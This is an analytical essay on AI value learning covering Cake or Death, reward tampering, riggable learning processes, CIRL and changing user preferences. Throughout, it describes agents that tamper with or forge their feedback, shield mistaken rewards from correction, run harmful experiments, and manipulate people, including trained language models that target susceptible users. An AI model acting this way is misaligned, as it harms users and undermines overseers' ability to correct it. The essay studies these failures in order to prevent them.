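The remaining failure involved the sentence "the moral option is the hard one". The agent can make three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and it learns which is which before choosing. There are four possible hidden states, because either option may be easy and either may be right. If the agent knows that a truthful source would say this sentence, it must rule out the two states where the easy option is right. It will then make one of the hard thing and score 1 whether or not it listens, so it has no reason to avoid listening. If it doesn't know what the source would say, all four states have a probability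 of 0.25. Without listening, it makes three of the easy thing, for an expected score of 1.5. If it listens, it scores 3 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2.

All three results follow from one identity. If no action can change θ, then for every action a,

Σ_o P(o | a) × P(θ | o, a) = P(θ)

where o is an observation the agent might receive. This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The same derivation works if the agent also assumes some fact h, as long as h was settled before the agent acted. In the POMDP these equalities hold automatically, because a single set of joint probabilities covers both the ethical reward and what people will say about it.

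### When free information cannot hurt

Conservation prevents the agent from expecting its values to drift in a convenient direction. Good's theorem, which London and Mohseni extended to reflection on values, implies that asking a question also can't lower the agent's expected reward if asking carries no penalty. The calculation multiplies the probability of each answer by the expected reward of each action given that answer. In Cake or Death this gives 0.5 for baking after "cake", 1.5 for killing after "death", and 0 for the two mismatches. An agent that acts without asking has to choose one action for both answers, so the most it can expect is 1.5. An agent that asks can choose the best action for each answer, which never gives a lower total and here gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

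In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Gathering the information must not change the thing the agent wants to know about, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst option available, and who would do better not to learn anything. Armstrong's naive agent similarly expects its future self to understand the evidence but choose by the wrong standard.

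Asking a person a question can resemble Costello's test. If an owner has never thought about whether the child's sleep matters, the robot's question may create the preference it was meant to reveal. The identity above then fails, because θ is no longer independent of the agent's actions.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. Someone glances at a clock with 60 unmarked positions and can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of these are even. The evidence therefore always favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if it wins will buy the losing bet every time they look first. The example depends on the disputed idea that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. A POMDP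 rules this out because the agent always knows which observation arrived. That assumption is reasonable when the feedback is a typed "yes", but less so when it is a hesitant tone of voice.

Good's theorem also requires precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. A designer who thinks nobody can justify an exact probability for each ethical view therefore can't rely on it.

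### Would the agent tamper with its reward?

Abel and colleagues answer Bostrom's worry about tampering by pointing to agents that know their reward function and so gain nothing from altering a reward signal. They compare such an agent to the utility-maximising agent that Bostrom suggested as a possible solution.

This reply does not quite cover their proposal, because their ethical learner doesn't know which candidate reward is correct. It does have a fixed function R(x, θ, a), and it receives no reward signal it could inflate. In Cake or Death, its only informative observations are the programmer's answers, so Bostrom's worry becomes whether the agent would interfere with those answers.

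*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several designs in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1.

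| Design | Best behaviour for the agent |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Makes both rocks and diamonds count as +1, then collects both |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and anticipates changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and ignores future changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
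| Treats the intended reward as hidden and knows the user is trustworthy | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The first two rows support part of Abel and colleagues' reply. An agent that judges its plans by a known function does not inflate its reward, but it may protect a mistaken function from the person who could correct it. The hidden-reward agent has a reason to seek that correction. This is a better argument for their proposal than the one they gave, because it applies to an agent that is still uncertain about its goal.

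Everitt and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the only reason a hidden-reward agent can have to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. The assumptions are that the feedback doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, that it gives the agent information only about the reward and not about how the world works, and that the reward doesn't depend on the feedback. An owner who says "don't vacuum, she always wakes up" breaks the second assumption, because the robot also learns something about the child. The robot might then also want the owner's feedback in order to learn about the child, which is usually harmless.

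In Cake or Death, forging an answer is useless to the agent if its observation model accounts for forgeries. If the agent can write "death" on the programmer's screen itself, it can do so whichever utility is right, so the forged answer leaves its belief at 0.5. Killing is still worth only 1.5, compared with 2 for asking honestly. But if the model treats every "death" on the screen as coming from a truthful programmer, the agent will accept its own forgery as proof.

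Experience may not correct such a model. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from data how feedback depends on that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship. One common choice is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so choose better options more often. This assumption fits a person who is trying to complete the task, but not feedback that the agent has corrupted. A bad model can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

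An agent that knows the reward function can still go wrong if it applies the function to its camera image. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, and it gains from doing this if its reward is calculated from the image. The POMDP's reward depends on the hidden state instead, so an agent that remembers taping up the pictures has no reason to believe it has more diamonds. It still needs some way to recognise a diamond in its internal representation of the world, which is harder to arrange in a neural network than in a grid.

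Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, raise a more basic difficulty. When people send a large reward to show that they are pleased with something in the world, the agent has to infer what pleased them. It could hypothesize that the goal is the state of the world people had in mind, or that the goal is the arrival of the reward message itself. Both hypotheses predict the same messages, so no observation can rule out the second. An agent that adopts the second will try to control the channel that delivers the messages. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes such an agent, which reads its reward through a camera. It would never stop trying to keep a 1 in view of the camera, and could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or human interference.

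Cake or Death avoids this problem because its designer allowed only two candidate rewards, neither of which gives points for messages. Using prior knowledge this way is legitimate, but it becomes harder when a designer wants a large, flexible set of candidates that might include the right one. *Superintelligence and wireheading* adds that even an agent with a utility function over real states of the world might wirehead if one part of its algorithm became much more capable than the rest. The POMDP can't represent that risk because it treats the agent as a single decision-maker.

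The hidden-state design therefore answers Bostrom well when the candidates and the observation model are right. Everitt and colleagues' result is about what an agent would gain by tampering, and they leave developing and testing practical algorithms based on the design to later work.

### The Burning Room

Cake or Death has only one kind of uncertainty and no penalty for asking. In the Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object. This is a better test because asking carries a penalty and either the robot or the object could be destroyed. The hidden state records whether there is a fire, whether the robot or the object has been destroyed, whether the object is safely with the person, and whether the person values the robot more than the object. The rewards are as follows.

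| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The object arrives safely by the short route | 10 |
| The object arrives safely by the long route | 6 |
| The fire destroys the object | −10 |
| The fire destroys the robot, and the person values the object more | −5 |
| The fire destroys the robot, and the person values the robot more | −20 |
| The robot asks which matters more | −0.5 |

If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7, and the long route loses the object with probability 0.05. Abel and colleagues give these values for a room that is on fire:

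| Policy | The robot matters more | The object matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Take the short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ |

Without a fire, the short route is worth 10 and the long route 6, whatever the person prefers. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should take the short route if there is no fire and ask first if there is one.

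The first half of this conclusion is right. The second half depends on how likely the robot thinks it is that the object matters more, and the paper gives no starting belief for this problem. The calculations in the rest of this Burning Room discussion check the paper's figures and do not come from it.

Suppose the robot gives each preference a probability of 0.5 and does not discount. Asking is worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.6. Taking the long route without asking is worth 5.7, so the robot should do that instead. Abel and colleagues left out policies that respond to the fire without asking because they considered the behaviour uninteresting. But at even odds, the policy they recommend does worse than one of these, which takes the long route if there is a fire and the short route otherwise.

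Let p be the probability that the object matters more. The three policies are then worth

- 5.7 for the long route
- −11 + 17.5p for the short route
- 5.2 + 0.8p for asking, without discounting

Asking beats the long route when p is above 0.625 and beats the short route when p is below about 0.97. Between these values the robot should ask, but the advantage is at most about 0.26 points. If the discount factor γ is below about 0.96, asking is not best for any p.

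### Recomputing the values

The printed values also don't all follow from the printed rewards. The long route delivers the object 95% of the time and loses it 5% of the time, so its value in a fire should be 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. The printed value of 5.7 leaves out the penalty for losing the object.

The two values for the short route rest on different assumptions about the object. The −11 comes from 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, where the object arrives only if the robot survives, while the 6.5 comes from 10 − 0.7 × 5, where it arrives even if the robot burns. Whether the object arrives shouldn't depend on what the person prefers. The story can be made consistent in three ways, and the long route is worth 5.2 in all of them.

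| If the robot burns, the object… | Short route, robot matters more | Short route, object matters more | When asking is best, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrives safely anyway | −4 | 6.5 | p between about 0.38 and 0.95 |
| stays in the room undamaged | −11 | −0.5 | never |
| burns too | −18 | −7.5 | never |

In the first version, Abel and colleagues' recommendation holds at even odds, because asking is worth 5.35 and taking the long route is worth 5.2. This small advantage disappears if γ is below about 0.974. This version also requires the robot to get the object out of the room before the fire destroys it.

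In the other two versions, the long route is better whichever the person prefers. The robot may be completely unsure about the person's values, and those values may matter a great deal to the person, but no answer could change what it should do. Asking would only lose it 0.5. Skyrms gives the general rule that free information has no value if every possible result leads to the same act, or if the agent is already certain of the result.

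As in the hallway example, ordinary facts can determine whether a question about values is worth asking. In the version where the object stays undamaged, let d be the probability that the short route destroys the robot. The short route is better under both preferences if d is below 0.16, and the long route is better under both if d is above 0.32. The person's answer can change the decision only if d is between these figures. With the 0.5 penalty for asking, and if the two preferences are equally likely, the robot should ask only if d is between about 0.19 and 0.25. A good heat sensor might therefore let the robot estimate d well enough to tell that it doesn't need to ask.

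None of this undermines the POMDP as a method, because a correct solver would find the right policy for whatever numbers it received. But the Burning Room does not show that uncertainty about values is itself a reason to ask. The errors also show how easily a designer can change an agent's ethical behaviour by treating one outcome inconsistently.

### Would the agent run horrible experiments?

Abel and colleagues argue that although their agent values information, it would not do terrible things to get it. An optimal agent gathers information only when the benefit outweighs the potential harm, so they say it would not perform "horrible medical experiments" on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical.

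The argument is sound if the agent already gives enough weight to the possibility that the experiments are very wrong, but it fails in the paper's own version of Cake or Death. Suppose nobody can answer the agent's question, but it can kill one person, learn from the reaction which utility is right, and then still choose between baking a cake and killing three people. If cake is right, it scores 0 for the experiment and 1 for the cake. If death is right, it scores 1 for the experiment and 3 for the later killings. The agent therefore expects an average of 2.5 with the experiment and at most 1.5 without it, so it chooses to kill the first person.

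A large enough penalty for wrongful killing can prevent this. If each wrongful death subtracts L points, the experiment is worth 2.5 − L/2, while baking a cake immediately is worth 0.5, so the agent skips the experiment only if L is more than 4. The penalty must be larger if the agent starts with a lower probability that killing is wrong. With a starting probability of 0.1, L would have to be more than 36.

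Even an agent that strongly doubts an action is ethical may try it if it expects to use the result many times. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a type of experiment is gravely wrong, with a penalty of 100 for performing it. If such experiments are acceptable, each is worth 1 point, and the agent could perform 1,000 of them. The first experiment will reveal whether they are wrong, and the agent will stop if they are. Without discounting, the plan has an expected gain of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and an expected harm of 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the agent performs the first experiment even though it thinks doing so is probably gravely wrong.

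Abel and colleagues could reply that the agent would normally be able to learn with less loss of reward by asking people what they think of the experiments before performing one. An honest answer might settle the matter for a loss of 0.5 points. This is an advantage over an agent that learns only by trying things, but it depends on the agent having someone to ask and trusting the answer. If the agent expects people to be evasive or mistaken, a more intrusive method may look worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about the user's preferences. Their result rules out any wish to make the feedback less informative, but it doesn't rule out forceful interrogation.

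The protection also disappears if no candidate reward penalizes the harm. Both candidates in Cake or Death give 0 for a wrongful killing, so the agent cannot learn from the programmer's answers that such a killing is worse than doing nothing. To keep an agent from learning that an act is seriously wrong by committing it, the designer has to include a candidate that penalizes the act heavily enough, and give that candidate enough probability, before the agent begins to learn.

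## Can the agent still steer what it learns?

In Abel and colleagues' model, θ, the part of the hidden state that identifies the ethical reward, is fixed before the agent starts to act, so the agent can't gain by avoiding a question or forging an answer. Many procedures that look like learning lack this property. For example, a designer might write "start at 50–50 between cake and death, then go by what people say". This gives the agent starting probabilities and a rule for updating them, but there may be no fact for it to find out.

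### Happy Harry and Gory Gertrude

Armstrong illustrated this with another version of Cake or Death. The world contains 100 Happy Harrys, who always answer "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who always answers "death". The agent decides whom to ask. Before asking, it creates the next generation of 1,000 people and chooses how many will be Harrys and how many Gertrudes. It can also ask nobody, or remove its own learning process.

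Suppose the agent can again make one cake or cause three deaths, and it adopts whichever utility the respondent names. Asking a Harry is worth 1, asking nobody is worth 1.5 and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so the agent looks for Gertrude. If the designer insisted on a randomly chosen respondent, the agent would make all 1,000 new people Gertrudes, so that about 91% of the population would answer "death". A random answer would then be worth about 2.8, compared with about 1 if the agent had created only Harrys.

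A POMDP with a fixed θ removes this incentive, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do. The agent knows in advance what each person will say, and they would say it whichever utility was right, so their answers aren't evidence about which one is. Its credence stays at 0.5, and it causes three deaths. For the answers to matter, the designer has to decide what fact they are evidence of. If θ is defined as what most people alive at the start prefer, the agent already knows that the answer is cake, and adding new Gertrudes doesn't change that.

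### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases. An agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each, and the full sequence of actions and observations is a complete history h. An environment μ fixes the probability of each next observation given the actions and observations so far, and the agent starts with probabilities ξ over the possible environments. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history.

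A learning process ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). The definition is deliberately broad. As *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the theory, points out, it covers question-and-answer sessions as well as algorithms that watch people. It also covers an agent that writes down its own reward and then reads it. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

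Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

so it scores each history by the rewards it would believe in at the end of that history, as Dewey's value learner does.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. The banker reward R_B is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor reward R_D yields 1.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be some rule η that gives probabilities over rewards for each environment, such that for every history

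P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in, then uses η to get from the environment to the reward function. Being unriggable is the weaker condition that Armstrong had called conservation of expected ethics. It means that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with, such as ½R_B + ½R_D, is the same whatever policy it follows from any point in the history onwards. Whether the child's learning process meets either condition depends on what the child believes about the parents.

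| What the child believes | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable, and therefore unriggable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle row, neither parent is more likely to say "banker", so the child can't shift the average. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of R_B if it asks the mother and of R_D if it asks the father. No η allows both outcomes, because it would have to make R_B right for one and R_D right for the other in the same environment.

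Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Beliefs about the environment obey conservation of expected evidence, so their average is fixed, and η converts this into a fixed average over rewards.

Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, and so the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. In the coin-toss case, the equivalent process assigns (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D to the environment where both parents say "banker", and an even mixture of R_B and R_D to those where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages the two environments that remain possible and gets R_B. This process uses a reward function that was not among the original candidates and that penalises the child for succeeding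 as a doctor.

An agent with an unriggable learning process can still misbehave. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes the reward 1 if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the button because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's earlier conditional requirement rules this out, since the button changes the reward for any given result of the toss. The theorem gives an uninfluenceable process that would also make the agent press the button, but its set of environments has to include ones where pressing the button changes how the coin lands. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language guide to the paper, warns that the larger set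 may contain "impossible" environments.

The guide also distinguishes learning something from learning the right thing. In its example, an agent must find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it learns about the world, but half the time it adopts the opposite of what people want. It could avoid this error by first identifying the honest guard and accepting only that guard's answer. But if it expects to hear "cake" and would find death easier to provide, it can put off becoming certain and use the delay to take control of the honest guard.

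### A choice that is worse under every candidate

An agent with a riggable learning process may do more than favour an easy goal. For example, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right.

| Action | Under the banker reward | Under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
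| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns, but the child asks the mother because it compares the 9 it will score as a would-be banker with the 1 it will score as a would-be doctor. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* quotes a comment with a nastier case. If an agent gives someone heroin, it will see their ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks first, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 either way, yet the agent gives the heroin because it expects to score 5 by doing so and only 1 by asking.

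Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. If the process is riggable, the candidates can always be replaced with other reward functions that lead the optimal agent to make such a choice, even though the learning rule stays the same.

Their remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened under some default policy. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can then write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had they never switched it on, it can still write a note, but the note isn't evidence of what that reward is.

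The researchers tested this in a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent treats whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her as the correct reward, and the researchers judged both agents by that standard.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent expects | Standard agent really gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
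|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the answer is unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, just as the agent in the sophisticated Cake or Death caused three deaths. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

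The counterfactual agent needs a correct prediction of what would have happened, and someone has to define "asking" and "parent" for it. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance.

### A fixed reward with a wrong observation model

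A POMDP with a static hidden reward meets the stronger definition because the environment includes θ, the agent's actions cannot change θ, and η returns θ. The agent's final belief in a given θ is the sum of its probabilities for the environments with that θ, which is the formula above.

But the formula uses the agent's own probabilities, ξ, which may be wrong. *CIRL wireheading* describes an agent that moves between two states, the first of which its supervisor prefers. In the second, the agent's sensors are faulty, so when the supervisor acts to get back to the first state, the agent records the action that means staying. It concludes that the supervisor likes the second state and remains there. Its Bayesian updating is correct under ξ, but in reality where it goes determines what it comes to believe. Requiring several sources of evidence before trusting a state would help somewhat, but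 a whole cluster of states could be faulty in the same way.

The agent in that example makes its mistake by accident. Researchers long disagreed about whether an agent might seek out such a mistake in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called the assistance game, in which a human and an agent share a reward that only the human knows.

### Is CIRL "solely a learning process"?

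Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) argued that a CIRL agent can influence the reward it is supposed to learn. CIRL specifies little about the human except that they know the reward. An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational, and that can predict and manipulate them, could therefore force someone to confirm that an easy reward was the right one. Armstrong thought a more varied set of assumptions about human error wouldn't help, because the agent would have the same incentive to manipulate which one it chose.

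Paul Christiano replied that Armstrong was describing a very odd agent. In the usual Bayesian approach, people's values exist before the agent acts and cause what people say. An agent that wrongly believes people's statements are perfectly reliable also believes that it can't influence what they say, so it has no reason to try. Christiano said he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared.

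Another participant, who posts as jessicata, gave a numerical example. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, making a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, making a dose worth −5. The agent assumes that people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had heroin. A dose is then worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and yields no extra information, so the agent doesn't give one. In fact, a person who has been given heroin will say they want it. If someone else gives them a dose, their "yes" raises the agent's probability that they like it from 0.4 to about 0.73, and another dose looks worth about 2.3. The agent's wrong model therefore misleads it after the first dose, but the agent has no reason under that model to give the first dose itself.

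Jessicata then described a design that would lead the agent to steer what it learns. Suppose the agent predicts people's behaviour with one model and interprets it with another. The first correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say "yes", but the second still assumes that a "yes" is 80% reliable. The agent foresees that giving a dose will lead it to believe the dose was worth 2.3, so it gives the dose deliberately. She said that nobody she knew of had proposed such a design, and Christiano saw no reason to build one. Designers may still be tempted towards it, because an agent can learn to predict behaviour from data but, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out, can't learn from data how behaviour depends on the true reward. A designer who keeps improving the predictions without changing the interpretation will end up with two models that disagree.

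Armstrong said this wasn't his argument. He did want one model to predict what people do and another to infer their preferences from it, but he said the two need not conflict. An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational can fit any behaviour it predicts by making the reward complicated enough. If people refuse heroin when asked but want more once they have had it, a reward in which heroin has value only when somebody forces it on them first explains both facts. An agent that accepts this reward will force heroin on people without tricking any part of itself.

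The argument resumed in 2020 in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, where Armstrong answered the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had argued that a CIRL game has a true reward by construction, so an optimal policy must respect conservation of expected evidence and can't rig its learning. Armstrong replied that an agent can behave exactly as if it were rigging its learning when it is only maximising a strange reward. Shah agreed, and said he had claimed only that an optimal agent would not rig its learning relative to the game's own starting probabilities. If those probabilities or the update rule are bad, the agent will be bad too. Armstrong accepted this for values the agent truly can't influence.

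Christiano, jessicata and Shah were right that a unified Bayesian agent with a fixed hidden reward does not steer its own learning. But Armstrong was also right that such an agent could still decide to drug a person. Whether it does depends on the candidate rewards and the assumptions that connect them to behaviour. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gave the simplest case, an agent certain from the start that the right reward is how much its teacher smiles. No action can change that belief, so the learning process is unriggable, but the agent still has an incentive to inject the teacher with something that causes smiling.

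Armstrong's more benign example is a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't mind if an agent gently argued for trying strawberries, but would object strongly if it used the same method to promote heroin. Any rule that separates the two cases must define which changes in a person's tastes are legitimate, and a fixed θ can't represent such changes.

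### People whose values change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models changes in the person with a dynamic reward MDP, where θ represents their current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ can change at every step, and the agent's actions affect how it changes. Designers could add this changing θ to the hidden state of a POMDP and use the same solver, but they would still have to choose which θ to use when evaluating each action, a choice that can't be made mathematically.

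In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He values each showing at −100 now but would value it at 100 once converted. An agent that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur loses 100 on the first showing and gains 100 on each later one, so it converts him if it is planning for three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent, predictable switch between them. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the switch than they could ever be without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

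The hallway robot is in this position if it can change its owner's mind. Its best cleaning is worth 8 if the owner cares about the child's sleep and 10 if the owner cares about speed, so persuading the owner that naps don't matter would earn the robot 2 more every time it cleaned.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result is better evidence of what training rewards than of how easily real people are manipulated. The models also treated approval as the reward itself, which an agent with a hidden reward would not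 do. But such an agent acquires the same incentive to manipulate users if its designer defines the reward as whatever the user currently wants.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing the person can pay, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence is even more attractive |
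| The person at the start | The agent holds people to their old preferences |
| The person as they would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction is allowed |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
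| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to pick the version, and the agent may still push the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than without the agent | Often only inaction is allowed |

A POMDP whose θ records what the person wanted when the agent started belongs in the third row. The agent has no incentive to make Bob easier to please, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever stopped believing. It can also change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would detest the life once he had it. An agent that follows Derek's original preferences would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

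Under the rule in the last row, the agent may do only what is at least as good as its absence under every candidate, whereas in the heroin and career examples it did something worse under every candidate. The rule protects Bob from conversion, since his present self objects to it. But his converted self would object to almost anything else, so the agent does nothing. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of optimal behaviour will cover all such cases, but they take some hope from the fact that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

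Later work hasn't closed the gap. The algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) can handle a person's preferences changing in every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, and therefore on what the agent did.

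Freezing people's preferences would avoid that, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that anchoring people to their current values could cut them off from experiences that would have changed them. The paper also warns that agents may acquire a hidden incentive to make users more predictable, and it expects closely aligned systems to have more influence because people will trust them more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure and govern AI's influence on how preferences form, since systems that people use constantly can't avoid having some.

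## What can human feedback reveal about the reward?

Even if an owner's values stay fixed and the robot can't change them, the robot still has to learn them from what the owner does and says. The observation model turns this behaviour into evidence about the candidate rewards, using a different formula for each kind of feedback.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a person who acts while the agent watches. If the person takes action a in state s, the probability of that choice under a candidate reward R is

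P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ_a′ exp(α Q*(s, a′, R))

Here Q*(s, a, R) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. This is the Boltzmann-rational model of the person again. α expresses how much the agent trusts the person to choose well. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and when α is large they almost always choose the best action. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible reward R given the demonstration. The formula assumes that the person is trying to collect reward, not experimenting or teaching.

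Suppose the hallway robot sees its owner sweep while someone naps. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to speed mattering most and 0.5 to sleep mattering most. Vacuuming is worth 10 and sweeping 4 if speed matters most, and −10 and 8 if sleep does. With α = 0.2, an owner who cares about speed sweeps with probability 0.23, and one who cares about sleep sweeps with probability 0.97. The robot's probability for sleep therefore rises to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.23), or about 0.81. If the owner had vacuumed, it would have fallen to about 0.03. Vacuuming is stronger evidence because it is a much worse mistake for an owner who cares about sleep than sweeping is for one who cares about speed.

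The result depends heavily on α. The same act of sweeping raises the probability of sleep to only 0.63 if α is 0.05 and to more than 0.99 if α is 1.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the Bayesian method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. They used two imperfect simulated experts, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returned a single reward function, and its policies lost less reward.

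Some people can't demonstrate a task but can judge it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports coach who can't match the athletes but whose comments still improve them. Such a person can compare two recordings of the agent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they prefer history ξ₁ to history ξ₂ is

P(ξ₁ preferred | R) = exp(β G(ξ₁)) / (exp(β G(ξ₁)) + exp(β G(ξ₂)))

where G is the return of a history under R, and β plays the same part as α. If the owner watches one recording of the robot vacuuming and one of it sweeping, and prefers the sweeping, the formula gives 0.81 again. A choice between two recordings and a choice between two actions are the same choice here.

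When recordings stop before the task is over, a person may prefer the one with the lower return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps to the right. Each step loses 1 point, so the longer clip has the lower return, but a sensible person may prefer it because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge will prefer the step to the left.

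An agent can misread that second person's choices. One existing model scores each step by how much worse it is than the best available step, and assumes that the person judges this correctly. An agent that uses this model and knows that the edges don't connect will conclude that something on the left is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy add to each clip's return a separate term for the future reward the person expects from where the clip ends. The mistaken belief then affects that term rather than the reward. They prove that under two axioms, any reward that fits the person's choices in this way also expresses the person's real preferences. In chess, for example, the agent could learn that people like capturing a queen only because they expect it to help them win.

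### Praise, blame and silence

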